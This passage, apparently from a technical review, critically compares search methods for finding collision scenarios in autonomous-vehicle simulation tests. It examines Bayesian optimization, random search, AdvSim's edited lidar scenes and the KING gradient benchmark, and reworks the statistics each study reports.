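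| Other car starts | Collisions, Sobol | Collisions, Bayesian optimization | Diversity of other car's paths, Sobol | Diversity of other car's paths, Bayesian optimization | Diversity of ego paths, Sobol | Diversity of ego paths, Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% | 11.03 | 12.15 | 10.86 | 10.73 |
| Front right | 12% | 35% | 11.56 | 12.10 | 10.65 | 9.57 |
| Behind | 3% | 21% | 13.85 | 12.39 | 0.39 | 4.48 |

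The search produced about 12, 26 and 16 episodes with collisions in the three layouts, against 0, 9 and 2 for Sobol sampling. The average closest distance was also shorter in every layout, most of all with the other car behind, where it was 1.98 metres instead of 4.22. In the first two layouts, the ego vehicle ran into the other car after it braked. In the third, the other car overtook and moved into the right lane ahead of the ego vehicle, whose planner ignored cars behind it. The planner's assumptions clearly caused these failures, so an engineer would know what to change.

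The advantage is smaller than the collision rates suggest for a tester who only needs to know whether the planner can fail. Sobol sampling also found failures in two of the three layouts. It found none with the other car in front, but a single set of 75 episodes can miss a small region of failures by chance. If 1% of the allowed goals led to a collision, 75 independent random draws would miss all of them 47% of the time.

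Scoring a search by its share of colliding episodes also rewards repeating a failure it has already found. Suppose a search finds its first collision on query 50 and spends the remaining 25 queries on tiny variations of it, all of which collide. Its collision rate is 26 out of 75, or 35%, but it has found only one fault in the planner. UCB tends to do this once its uncertainty elsewhere is low. Sobol sampling chooses its queries without using earlier results, so its collision rate is roughly the share of goals that are dangerous.

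The diversity figures are meant to address this. They are proportional to the average distance between paths across all pairs of episodes, ignoring anything after a collision. For the other car's paths, the search scored slightly higher than Sobol sampling in two layouts and slightly lower in the third, so it cannot have run most of its episodes in one small part of the search space.

The diversity figures cover all 75 episodes, including the harmless ones, so they are a poor measure of how much the collisions differ from each other. The 12 collisions in the first layout make up only 66 of the 2,775 pairs of episodes, so even if all 12 were identical, the diversity figure would fall by only about 2%. With 26 identical collisions, it would fall by about 12%. Measuring diversity among the collisions alone would have shown whether they differ.

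The figures for the ego vehicle are more informative in the layout where the other car is behind. With Sobol sampling, the ego vehicle drove almost the same path every time (0.39), which suggests that the car behind seldom affected it. The search raised this figure to 4.48 by finding goals that brought the other car into the ego vehicle's way, which most of the evenly spread Sobol goals did not do.

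### Against a complete grid

Awasthi and colleagues did simulate a complete grid for their highway planner, and their counts make it possible to work out how random sampling would have done. The planner, which also used model predictive control, drove on a straight two-lane highway behind a slower vehicle and had to follow it, stop or overtake. The first test varied three parameters:

- the ego vehicle's speed, from 5 to 25 m/s
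- the speed of the vehicle ahead, from 0 to 20 m/s
- the gap between them at the start, from 50 to 100 metres

With eleven values of each, the grid had 1,331 scenarios.

The planner treated keeping clear of the vehicle ahead as a hard constraint, and no collisions occurred. However, the ego vehicle left the road in 56 scenarios, and in 52 the planner could not find a valid plan at the start. Awasthi and colleagues ran four versions of the search ten times each, with a limit of 150 simulations, and counted how many simulations it took to find both types of failure. The two versions that used Thompson sampling found both types in every run. Their mean and median were below 100 simulations, which the researchers present as an order of magnitude fewer than the grid.

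Drawing scenarios at random from the same grid would also usually find both types of failure without running every scenario. Each type occurs in about 4% of the scenarios, so a random tester would need about 25 draws on average to find a given type, and about 37 to find both. The reported numbers therefore do not show that the surrogate helped.

The two versions that used probability of improvement did worse than random draws would have. One missed a type of failure in five of its ten runs and the other in two. With 150 random draws, the chance of missing either type is about 0.4%. The worse version scored each simulation by the ego vehicle's largest sideways displacement and counted 3.5 metres or more as a failure. When the planner found no plan, the vehicle never moved, and the simulation recorded 1.75 metres, the vehicle's ordinary position in the lane. One of the two target failures was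 therefore scored as harmless, and the search found the other and stayed near it.

The second test added the ego vehicle's sideways starting position, the speed of a wind gust and the friction of the road. To keep the grid manageable, Awasthi and colleagues used only five values for each of the two vehicle speeds, which gave 19,800 scenarios. Eleven values for each speed, as in the first test, would have given about 96,000. Because the grid is the baseline, the apparent reduction in scenarios tested depends heavily on such choices.

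Thompson sampling again quickly found scenarios in which vehicles left the road. In some runs, it took much longer to find a scenario with no valid plan, and one run needed 472 simulations. A version that alternated each iteration between fitting the surrogate to displacement and fitting it to the planner's status found this rarer failure sooner and more consistently. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method scales well, with two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid.

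That conclusion is too strong, because neither type of failure became much rarer in the six-parameter problem. Strong winds and icy roads made the vehicle leave the road in 6,174 scenarios, or 31% of the grid, compared with 4% in the first test. The planner found no valid plan in 720 scenarios, or 3.6%, almost the same share as before. Random draws would have found both types after about 28 simulations on average, fewer than the search's 30 initial samples. The chance that they would need 472 simulations is less than one in ten million. The test shows that a search guided by one score can miss a common failure that the score does not measure, and that adding a second score can correct this. It does not show how the number of simulations needed grows with the number of parameters.

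A fitted model helps more when failures are rare. If one scenario in a thousand fails, random sampling needs a thousand simulations on average to find a failure, which takes almost 17 hours at a minute each. A graded score could shorten the search by showing which scenarios were near misses. In the obstacle-avoidance tests by Zhu and colleagues, which are closer to this situation, Latin hypercube sampling found few collisions and their search found many more.

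### One number and a hundred pedestrians

The pedestrian study by Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) had the shortest description of all, a single parameter for the car's distance in seconds when the pedestrian appeared. They considered a grid feasible, and with as many simulations per pedestrian as the search used, its points would have been only 0.2 seconds apart.

The pedestrian's behavior came from COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide to cross and start walking. Each of the 100 simulated pedestrians had different settings for these abilities. For eight of them, the smallest time gap to the car fell below 1.5 seconds, the study's threshold for a dangerous encounter.

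Most of these encounters began with the car 6 to 10 seconds away, and none was dangerous every time. Because the pedestrian's behavior is partly random, the lowest of 60 results is partly due to chance, so a tester has to run a setting several more times to learn how dangerous it is.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers had used Autoware, an open-source autonomy stack with its own perception and planning. The search required 6,000 simulations, so they switched to CARLA's simple built-in controller, which could run large batches automatically. That controller does not actively yield to pedestrians, so the eight dangerous encounters are weak evidence of how a complete stack would behave.

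Wang, Dogar and colleagues then used the eight encounters to choose a better braking distance for the controller. Over all 100 pedestrians, the smallest time gap rose from 1.05 to 1.80 seconds. Tuning on eight randomly chosen encounters instead raised it to 1.23 seconds, still below the threshold. This suggests that the search had found useful cases, but the evaluation favored them because it included the eight encounters used for tuning, and the tuning accepted only braking distances that kept all eight above 1.5 seconds. The other 92 had been above the threshold from the start. A fairer test would use pedestrians not used in the tuning.

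They also tuned the controller against a "jaywalker" model, in which the pedestrian dashes into the road, freezes halfway across or retreats. The smallest gap was then 1.62 seconds, but compared with tuning on the eight encounters found by the search, the car braked sharply more often (in 38% of encounters rather than 17%) and lost five times as much time. Whether that is overcautious depends on how often real pedestrians behave this way, which cannot be determined from the simulation.

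### What a short description leaves out

All of these searches could be short because most of the motion was already fixed. No number of simulations will test behavior that the parameters cannot express. In the hazard-analysis study, the pedestrian crosses at one speed and one angle in each simulation, so that pedestrian cannot stop halfway or turn back the way the jaywalker does. In the highway study, none of the six parameters sets when the vehicle ahead brakes, so the search cannot show what the planner does if that vehicle brakes hard while the ego vehicle is pulling out to overtake.

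A learned traffic model reduces the problem because it can turn a goal's two coordinates into a complete and plausible movement. In the study by Mondelli and colleagues, changing only the goal made the other car brake in one layout and overtake in another. A tester would otherwise have needed separate parameters for each maneuver. The two coordinates still leave out a great deal, such as when a driver brakes. A distracted driver may be heading for the same place as an attentive one but brake two seconds later.

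Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover people who are drunk, distracted or panicking, because it assumes that the uncertainty about other drivers comes from not knowing their goals. They add that models trained on recorded traffic are good at producing likely behavior but poor at producing behavior outside their training data, and that such behavior causes a share of accidents too large to neglect. They propose combining the learned model with explicit models of how people behave.

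The tester can also add parameters. A third number for reaction delay would cover the distracted driver in this example with little extra work, but the tester has to think of that driver first. Describing the motion itself in more detail depends less on anticipating each behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that high-level descriptions cannot produce an actor that nudges towards the ego vehicle, and in *AdvSim* they let an actor's acceleration and steering change at every time step. This takes many more numbers, so the surrogate needs more simulations to identify which of them matter.

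## How does AdvSim make a recorded traffic scene dangerous?

AdvSim starts from a recording of real traffic, gives one vehicle a different path and edits the lidar data to match. It then runs the stack on the edited data, scores the resulting plan and uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next path. Wang and colleagues used AdvSim to search 409 recorded scenes and test four stacks, whereas the searches with one to six parameters each covered a few hand-built situations.

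For each scene, AdvSim works through these steps:

1. Pick the vehicle that comes closest to the ego vehicle.
2. Build a set of paths that this vehicle could plausibly drive.
3. Choose changes to the vehicle's starting position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering.
4. Compute the resulting path and replace it with the nearest path in the set.
5. Edit the lidar data so that the vehicle appears on the new path.
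6. Run the stack and score its plan.
7. Record the score and return to step 3, until the query budget runs out.

The path with the highest score becomes the new test scene.

### The scenes and the stacks

The recordings come from UrbanScenarios, a collection of 5,000 drives of 25 seconds each in several North American cities. In much of this material, no other vehicle is close enough to matter. Wang and colleagues therefore generated 100 possible ego paths for each type of maneuver, such as keeping or changing lanes, every two seconds in each drive. They then calculated the share of these paths that would hit another road user, ignoring stationary vehicles and the vehicle directly ahead. From each drive they kept the six seconds with the highest share, which left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation.

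All four stacks take in lidar data and a map and return a five-second plan. The simplest, IL (imitation learning), is a neural network trained on human driving that outputs the ego vehicle's future positions directly. NMP, from *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), predicts a penalty for every place the vehicle could be over the next few seconds, then scores many candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest penalty. PLT's planner, from *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019), adds up 30 hand-designed penalties for faults such as short gaps and harsh braking, using weights learned from human driving. P3, from *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020), estimates how likely each patch of road is to contain a road user and penalizes paths through patches that are likely to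 be occupied.

The selected scenes were hard before AdvSim changed anything. P3's plans led to a collision in 8.5% of them, compared with 1.78% on the test set that Sadat, Casas and colleagues used.

### From a vector of numbers to a path

A perturbation begins with four numbers that change the vehicle's starting position (x and y), heading and speed. Two more numbers at each time step set its acceleration and the rate at which its steering changes. Perturbing one vehicle over T time steps therefore takes 4 + 2T numbers.

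Wang and colleagues do not state T or the length of a time step, so the size of the search space can't be determined from the paper. They may have used half-second steps, as two of the stacks appear to. P3 forecasts traffic at half-second intervals, and one version of PLT's planner has separate weights for 21 time steps over ten seconds. With half-second steps, T would be 12 for a six-second scene and the search would have 28 parameters. With steps of a tenth of a second, T would be 60 and the search would have 124 parameters. Wang and colleagues call the space low-dimensional, which fits 28 better, but even 28 is more than four times the largest number of parameters in the hand-built highway tests.

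To turn the numbers into a path, AdvSim uses the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces a car's four wheels with one at the front and one at the rear and assumes that neither slides sideways. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its equations for the midpoint of the rear axle:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

Here x and y are the position, θ is the heading, v is the forward speed, L is the distance between the axles and φ is the angle of the front wheel. AdvSim describes steering by the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turning circle. *Optimal Vehicle Trajectory Planning for Static Obstacle Avoidance using Nonlinear Optimization* (2023) gives the conversion κ = tan φ / L, which shortens the third equation to

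dθ/dt = vκ

The search supplies the two remaining rates, the acceleration a = dv/dt and the rate of change of curvature dκ/dt. In the simplest version, a program multiplies each rate by the time step, adds the result to the current value, and repeats this until the scene ends. For a point further forward, such as the middle of the car, the direction of travel differs slightly from the heading while the car turns.

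Wang and colleagues set these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change in starting position, along each axis | ±5 m |
| Change in starting speed | ±5 m/s |
| Change in starting heading | ±45° |
| Acceleration | ±2 m/s² |
| Curvature | ±0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 m) |
| Rate of change of curvature | 0.05 per metre per second |
| Sideways acceleration | ±3 m/s² |

Together, the limits still allow abrupt movements. Sideways acceleration is v²κ, so a car travelling at 10 m/s can reach a curvature of 0.03 per metre, which takes 0.6 seconds. If it holds that curvature, two seconds after the start of the maneuver it has turned by 29 degrees and moved 4.3 metres sideways, more than the width of a typical lane. Changing the starting position alone can also put the vehicle in the next lane.

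AdvSim restricts braking much more, to about 2 m/s². A driver making an emergency stop on a dry road can slow down at about 8 m/s², so AdvSim cannot test how a stack responds when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

The limit on sideways acceleration helps keep the bicycle model accurate. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compared this model with a much more detailed vehicle simulation and treated it as valid while sideways acceleration stays below half the friction coefficient times gravity. A limit of 3 m/s² meets that condition on any road with a friction coefficient above about 0.61, which includes dry asphalt. The model cannot represent skids. According to *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), it neglects tire slip and so misses how a car's steering response changes with speed.

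### The set of allowed paths

A path that obeys the bicycle model can still run through a wall, so AdvSim filters paths before the search starts. It samples 200,000 random paths for the chosen vehicle and discards those that leave the road or hit another road user during the six seconds. It also discards those that would hit the ego vehicle on the route its human driver took in the recording. If fewer than 100 paths remain, AdvSim tries the next closest vehicle.

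The check against the human driver's route guarantees that every test scene has at least one collision-free solution. An actor that rams the ego vehicle wherever it goes would fail this check. The guarantee covers only collisions, and the human's route may no longer be comfortable or sensible once another vehicle's trajectory has changed.

During the search, AdvSim computes a path from each perturbation and replaces it with the nearest path in the allowed set. This projection makes the score jump. For example, a bus may have two neighboring allowed paths, only one of which hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. As the search gradually changes the perturbation, the bus stays on one path and the score stays the same until the other path becomes nearer. The bus then switches paths, and the score may change sharply.

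The score is therefore a step function of the perturbation, with at most one value for each allowed path. In a scene with the minimum of 100 paths, a tester could run them all with only 25 more queries than the search uses. Wang and colleagues do not report how many paths a typical scene had.

These steps make the score hard for an ordinary GP to model, because nearly identical perturbations can get very different scores, while distant ones can get the same score if they lead to the same path. AdvSim records each score with the path the vehicle actually took, which would help if the GP used that path as its input. The paper does not specify whether the GP used the path or the original perturbation.

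A sample of 200,000 paths is also sparse for 28 parameters. Splitting each parameter's range in half gives 268 million combinations, over 1,300 for every sampled path. Different controls can produce similar paths, so the gaps between paths are smaller than this suggests, but the nearest allowed path may still differ noticeably from the one the search proposed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the limited sample is also why collisions became less frequent when they moved three or more vehicles at once.

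### Editing the lidar data

A lidar sensor sends out rays in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. To move a vehicle, AdvSim first deletes the lidar points on it. This leaves a hole, because the vehicle had blocked the sensor's view of whatever was behind it. AdvSim fills the hole using LiDARsim, a simulator that builds background surfaces and vehicle shapes from real recordings. It then simulates the vehicle in its new position and keeps the shorter of the existing and simulated distances for each ray.

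Suppose one ray hit a bus at 12 metres in the recording. After AdvSim moves the bus, that ray continues to a building 30 metres away. Another ray reached a pedestrian at 20 metres in the recording, but the bus now blocks it at 14 metres. AdvSim keeps the shorter distance, so that ray no longer detects the pedestrian. If the bus blocks every ray that reached the pedestrian, the stack cannot detect that person.

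AdvSim can test perception as well as planning. In one scene from Wang and colleagues, AdvSim changes the path of a bus, and the ego vehicle then hits a crossing pedestrian whose own path is unchanged. In three of their four main examples, the ego vehicle hits a road user other than the vehicle AdvSim moved.

Editing also saves computing time. The ego vehicle's recorded movement is the same in every query, so AdvSim simulates the background once and then updates only the parts of the scan that change.

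### Running the stack and scoring the plan

The test is open-loop, so the stack plans only once, from one second of edited lidar data, and the other road users do not react to its plan.

Only the first second of the moved vehicle's path can influence the plan. If the vehicle starts to swerve three seconds later, the stack cannot respond, and it avoids a collision only if its original plan left enough room. With half-second steps, the first second depends on 8 of the 28 parameters. The other 20 mainly determine where the vehicle is when AdvSim checks for collisions (they can affect the first second only by changing which allowed path is nearest). A tester could therefore run the stack once and score its plan against many continuations with little computation, but AdvSim runs the stack again for every query.

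Lidar simulation of this kind already made closed-loop testing possible. Sadat, Casas and colleagues had used it to test P3 in 80 difficult scenes, with the stack replanning every tenth of a second. At that rate, a five-second test takes 50 runs of the stack instead of one. Several members of the AdvSim team later tested a complete stack in closed loop in *ADV3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where they searched for vehicle shapes, rather than movements, that caused failures.

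AdvSim's full score has three parts:

score = distance from the human's route + Σₜ collision costₜ + Σₜ rule and comfort costₜ

The first part of the score measures how far the stack's plan departs from what the human driver did in the recording. The second adds to the score for collisions at each time step, and the third covers lane violations, strong acceleration and jerky movement. The main experiments used only the first two parts because Wang and colleagues considered collisions the most important outcome. The first part gives the search a graded signal in scenes without a collision, but it can also raise the score when the stack drives well, for example when it changes lanes to avoid the moved vehicle and so departs from the human's route.

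### The search settings

Wang and colleagues scaled every parameter to between −1 and 1. They used a standard Gaussian process (GP) as the surrogate and upper confidence bound (UCB), with a multiplier of 3, as the acquisition function. They allowed 75 queries per scene, using the first 20 to gather initial data and the surrogate to choose the other 55.

These are small numbers for a search of this size. By Awasthi and colleagues' rule of thumb of two to five initial samples per parameter, 28 parameters would need 56 to 140 samples. Twenty would be enough for at most ten parameters, or three time steps. The high multiplier makes the search harder because it favors unexplored perturbations, and 75 queries leave most of the space unexplored.

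Wang and colleagues based their search on a method for attacking image classifiers, but left out two of its refinements for large search spaces because they considered their own space small enough to do without them. One refinement builds the surrogate from several GPs that each cover a few parameters, and the other automatically searches for a smaller set of directions that matter.

### How often the stacks collided

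The table shows the share of the 409 validation scenes in which the stack's plan led to a collision, before and after AdvSim moved one vehicle.

| Stack | Within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, AdvSim | Within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, AdvSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% | 8.9% | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 2.6% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 1.3% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 32.0% |

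For P3, the five-second figures mean about 131 scenes with a collision instead of 35. The average collision rate over the four stacks rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. This is an increase of 136%, though Wang and colleagues describe it as "over 200% more". Even averaging the four stacks' percentage increases gives only 163%.

Most of the collisions, for every stack, come in the last two seconds of the plan. P3 collided in 32.0% of scenes, and collisions after the third second account for 28.1 of those percentage points. Replanning might prevent many of these late collisions, so the three-second figures are probably a better guide to what would happen on the road. P3's three-second collision rate also rose almost fivefold, but only to 3.9%, or about 16 scenes.

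The results for IL show why these rates are a poor way to rank stacks. Among the stacks, IL collided most often in the original scenes but least often when each stack was tested on the scenes AdvSim built against it. IL collided in 26.4% of the scenes built against P3, slightly more than the 25.2% in scenes built against IL itself, so the search against IL must have missed failures it could have found. P3 collided in only 6.8% of the scenes built against IL, which were no harder for it than the originals.

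NMP had the largest increase in percentage points, possibly because it predicts its costs separately from its detections, so its planner may ignore a vehicle that the stack has detected. Sadat, Casas and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in 2020. Wang and colleagues note that NMP and PLT lost about the same amount of accuracy in perception and prediction, but PLT's driving worsened less. They attribute this to PLT's combination of hand-designed and learned costs.

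Perception got worse in the edited scenes. Average precision, a measure of how well a stack detects vehicles, fell from 81.7% to 72.7% for NMP and from 83.5% to 75.2% for PLT. Some of this drop may come from the editing itself, because the moved vehicle consists of simulated lidar points, which a detector may handle less well wherever the vehicle is. Wang and colleagues could have measured this effect by redrawing vehicles in their original positions, but they report no such test.

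Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 on scenes that AdvSim had generated from the training recordings, using the human driver's route as the correct answer. This reduced its collision rate on the altered validation scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%, compared with 21.1% after retraining on difficult but unaltered recordings. Neither retraining result measures how the retrained stack would perform against a new search aimed at it.

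### Comparison with other searches

Wang and colleagues ran four other search methods on P3. A genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations of 32 candidates. NES and Bandit-TD estimated the gradient from small groups of queries, and Bandit-TD also carried information from one step to the next. The fourth method, which they called "random search", was local random search, not uniform random search.

| Search | Queries per scene | GPU hours | Collisions within 5 s |
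|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | – | – | 8.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 75 | 0.06 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 1.33 | 23.3% |
| NES | 400 | 0.33 | 19.1% |
| Random search (local) | 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 0.08 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimization found the most collisions with the fewest queries. It beat the genetic algorithm by 5.2 percentage points, or about 21 scenes. If the two results were independent samples, that would be 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Both methods searched the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison could resolve whether the difference is due to chance, but the paper gives only totals from what appears to be a single run of each method. The leads over the other three methods are too large to be due to chance.

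The collision rate for Bayesian optimization is uncertain because the main results give 32.0% for P3 and this comparison gives 28.5%, a difference of about 14 scenes. Both entries list the same distance from the human's route (6.63), sideways acceleration (3.18) and jerk (2.18). Two separate runs would be unlikely to agree on all three, so one of the collision rates may be a mistake. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Bayesian optimization ranks first with either number.

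AdvSim attributes the success of Bayesian optimization to the small number of parameters and to a score that is not smooth, which makes gradients hard to estimate. The second reason is plausible for NES and Bandit-TD, which rely on gradient estimates, because the projection creates flat areas where a small change has no effect. However, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel also assumes smoothness, so the lack of smoothness does not explain why Bayesian optimization did well. It may have benefited from trying perturbations across the whole range, while local random search and the gradient methods moved outwards step by step.

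The computing times also weaken the usual argument for Bayesian optimization, which is that queries are slow. The GPU hours work out to about three seconds per query, because an open-loop test runs the stack only once. One GPU could run 9,600 queries in an eight-hour night, compared with 480 if each took a minute. With that many queries, drawing paths at random from the allowed set becomes a serious alternative, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

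## Does it still beat random search with hundreds of trajectory parameters?

Bayesian optimization did not beat random search in the most direct comparison so far. Hanselmann and colleagues tested several search methods with 160 to 640 trajectory parameters and gave each the same computing time. Bayesian optimization found a collision in 65.0% of its searches and uniform random search in 66.7%. AdvSim had earlier reported that Bayesian optimization did much better than the other methods it compared, but those did not include uniform random search.

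### The KING comparison

Hanselmann and colleagues took 20 routes through junctions from each of four CARLA towns, 80 in all, and added one, two or four other vehicles driving normally. The search then changed the steering and throttle of every added vehicle at every time step. A scene lasted 20 seconds at four steps per second, or 80 steps, so each added vehicle needed 160 parameters, for a total of 160, 320 or 640.

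The stack under test was AIM-BEV, a neural network trained to imitate a rule-based driver. It receives a bird's-eye map showing the true position of every vehicle, so the closed-loop test did not cover perception. The vehicles followed a kinematic bicycle model instead of CARLA's full physics, so a 20-second simulation took only about 1.3 seconds to compute.

A search succeeded if the ego vehicle hit one of the other vehicles while those vehicles stayed on the road and avoided each other. Each search had 180 seconds on one GPU. The table shows the share of the 80 routes on which the search succeeded.

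| Search | 1 actor (160 parameters) | 2 actors (320) | 4 actors (640) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% |
| KING (gradients) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |

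The reported rates correspond to 160 successes in 240 searches for uniform random search and 157 for Bayesian optimization. (The three rates for Bayesian optimization average 65.4%, so the printed overall figure is one search too low.) If the searches were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 searches. CMA-ES, with 164 successes, and SimBA, with 154, also differ from random search by no more than chance could explain. Bayesian optimization could still be a few percentage points better or worse than random search, but a lead of more than about seven points would be hard to reconcile with these results.

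KING clearly did better than the other methods, with 198 successes. Its "20% higher success rate" is a relative increase over CMA-ES, equal to 14 percentage points. KING sends gradients back through the model of the actors' motion, so each simulation gives it an estimated slope for every parameter, while the other methods get a single score.

The benchmark probably left room for a guided search to beat random search, even though random draws found many collisions. With one actor, random search succeeded on 50 of the 80 routes and KING, which uses gradients, succeeded on 69, so at least 19 of the routes where random search failed had a collision to find. Learning from earlier simulations could have helped on these routes, but Bayesian optimization succeeded on only 51 routes in total, one more than random search. It missed at least 18 routes on which KING found a collision.

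Some of those collisions may have been outside the region that random search sampled. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound on the random perturbations as 0.2, on a scale where full steering or throttle is 1. The researchers chose this bound after trying values from 0.01 to 0.3, so their random search was a tuned baseline.

The supplement also includes a much simpler search with three parameters, two for one vehicle's position and one for its heading. The search shifts and turns that vehicle one second before its closest approach to the ego vehicle. With four actors in the scene, random changes of up to 2 metres and 15 degrees produced a collision on 61.3% of routes. Bayesian optimization with 640 parameters reached 63.8%, or two more routes. The simple search models driving poorly because it makes the vehicle jump to a new position, but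 the comparison shows that the extra 637 parameters added little.

### How many simulations the searches could run

The supplement describes one evaluation of the score as a complete run of the simulation. Random search, SimBA and CMA-ES also took almost the same time per iteration, which is consistent with each running one simulation per iteration. Dividing the 180 seconds by the time per iteration therefore gives the number of queries.

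| | 1 actor | 2 actors | 4 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Seconds per iteration, random search | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Seconds per iteration, Bayesian optimization | 1.46 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| Queries, random search | 138 | 133 | 122 |
| Queries, Bayesian optimization | 123 | 108 | 87 |
| Queries per parameter, Bayesian optimization | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Bayesian optimization always ran fewer simulations than there were parameters. The rule of thumb of two to five initial samples per parameter would have required 320 to 3,200 simulations before it could start using its model to choose new ones. Fitting the model and choosing each simulation also took time, so with four actors Bayesian optimization ran 28% fewer simulations than random search. This overhead would be negligible for a stack that needs a minute per simulation, so the comparison is slightly unfair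 to Bayesian optimization as a method for slow simulators.

The overhead cannot explain why Bayesian optimization did worse than KING. With four actors, KING's time per iteration allowed about 89 simulations, compared with 87 for Bayesian optimization, but KING succeeded on 63 routes and Bayesian optimization on 51.

The first 20 queries of each Bayesian search were random, and most of its successes probably came from them. With one, two and four actors, the search found collisions on half the routes within 11.9, 10.0 and 22.1 seconds, or about 8, 6 and 11 simulations at its average speed. Early iterations may have been faster because the surrogate model was not yet in use, but even at random search's speed the figures would be only 9, 7 and 15. The surrogate then guided the remaining 67 to 103 queries, over which the success rate rose by at most 19 percentage points.

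Hanselmann and colleagues tuned the search separately for each number of actors. They tried between 1 and 50 initial random points and chose 20 in every case. They also tried UCB multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and chose 5 for one actor, 10 for two and 0.1 for four. There is no obvious reason why the best multiplier should fall a hundredfold between two actors and four. More likely, the multiplier hardly mattered, because a GP with so few simulations per parameter is about equally uncertain almost everywhere. The supplement doesn't give the kernel or length scales, though a poor choice of either could have kept the GP from learning anything useful.

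Bandit-TD did so badly partly because each of its iterations took about three times as long as a random search iteration, which left time for only 36 to 47 steps per route. With a longer time limit, it partly closed the gap to the other black-box methods.

### Why AdvSim and KING disagree

AdvSim's test on the P3 stack gave Bayesian optimization almost twice the collision rate of what Wang and colleagues called random search. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

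| | AdvSim | KING |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 28 for one actor if steps last half a second, 124 if a tenth | 160 to 640 |
| Queries per Bayesian search | 75 | 87 to 123 |
| Queries per parameter | 2.7 or 0.6 | 0.14 to 0.77 |
| Type of test | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
| Main part of the score | Collision cost and distance from the human's route | Average distance to the closest actor |
| Implausible paths | Replaced with the nearest allowed path | Count as failed searches |
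| Uniform random search included | No | Yes |

The missing baseline is the first thing to suspect. AdvSim's "random search" was SimBA ("simple black-box attack"), a method for fooling image classifiers. At each step, AdvSim's version picks one parameter at random and adds 0.25 to it, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score rises, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it moves the parameter the other way.

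SimBA explores little of the search space in 100 such steps. Moving a parameter from the middle of its range to a limit takes four steps, so moving all 28 would take 112. Many steps may also change nothing, because AdvSim replaces each path with the nearest allowed one. Uniform random search samples from the whole range starting with its first query and might have done much better.

However, KING also included SimBA, so the choice of baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Bayesian optimization beat SimBA by 13.8 percentage points in AdvSim but by only about one point in KING. The two studies may have tuned SimBA differently, though, and KING used a step size of 0.05 after trying values up to 0.2.

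Closed-loop testing alone is also unlikely to be the cause. In the highway-merging tests where two numbers set the other car's goal, Bayesian optimization found more collisions than evenly spread samples, even though the planner could react. Sarva and colleagues compared closed-loop searches over vehicle shapes, with each query taking about 12 minutes of GPU time. Bayesian optimization reduced the stack's detection accuracy from 98.7% to 50.3% after 100 queries. A search labelled "RS" reduced it to 52.4% after 500 queries, and trying all 746 shapes in a library reduced it to 52.7%. Another baseline used 243 queries, the size of a grid with three values for each of five parameters, so the search space was probably small.

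The score may have contributed. Wang and colleagues also ran AdvSim with a score based on the closest distance to the ego vehicle. The collision rate was 13.5%, compared with 32.0% for their usual score and 8.5% in the original scenes, so the distance score removed most of the search's benefit with the same number of parameters. Their collision cost mattered most, giving a collision rate of 30.6% when used alone, compared with 14.8% for distance from the human's route.

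KING's score also uses distance, but averages it over the whole scene. Suppose one car follows the ego vehicle at 8 metres for 20 seconds, while another crosses its path, misses it by half a metre and drives away. The second car comes much closer to causing a collision, but its average distance might be 20 metres, so the first car gets the better score. Even a surrogate that predicts this score accurately can therefore steer the search away from near-collisions. Random search doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the score and only checks whether a collision occurred.

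The score probably doesn't fully explain the poor result, because KING's gradient search used the same score and succeeded on far more routes. A distance score also suits KING's scenes better than AdvSim's, because the search controls every other vehicle in KING's scenes. In AdvSim, the ego vehicle often hits a road user that the search did not move.

The treatment of implausible paths also favored AdvSim. AdvSim filtered its paths before the search began, so it never queried one that left the road or hit other traffic. In KING, a vehicle could leave the road halfway through a simulation and end it without a valid collision. The score penalized this, so the surrogate also had to learn the effect of the penalties.

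The remaining possible explanations are the number of parameters and the query budget, but the two studies also differ in their scores and their treatment of implausible paths, so these effects cannot be separated. KING allowed more queries per search than AdvSim, so a small budget could explain the disagreement only relative to the number of parameters. The number of queries per parameter in AdvSim depends on its time step, which is not stated. With half-second steps, AdvSim would have had at least three times as many queries per parameter as KING. With steps of a tenth of a second, it would have had slightly fewer than KING's one-actor test, and the number of parameters would explain little of the disagreement.

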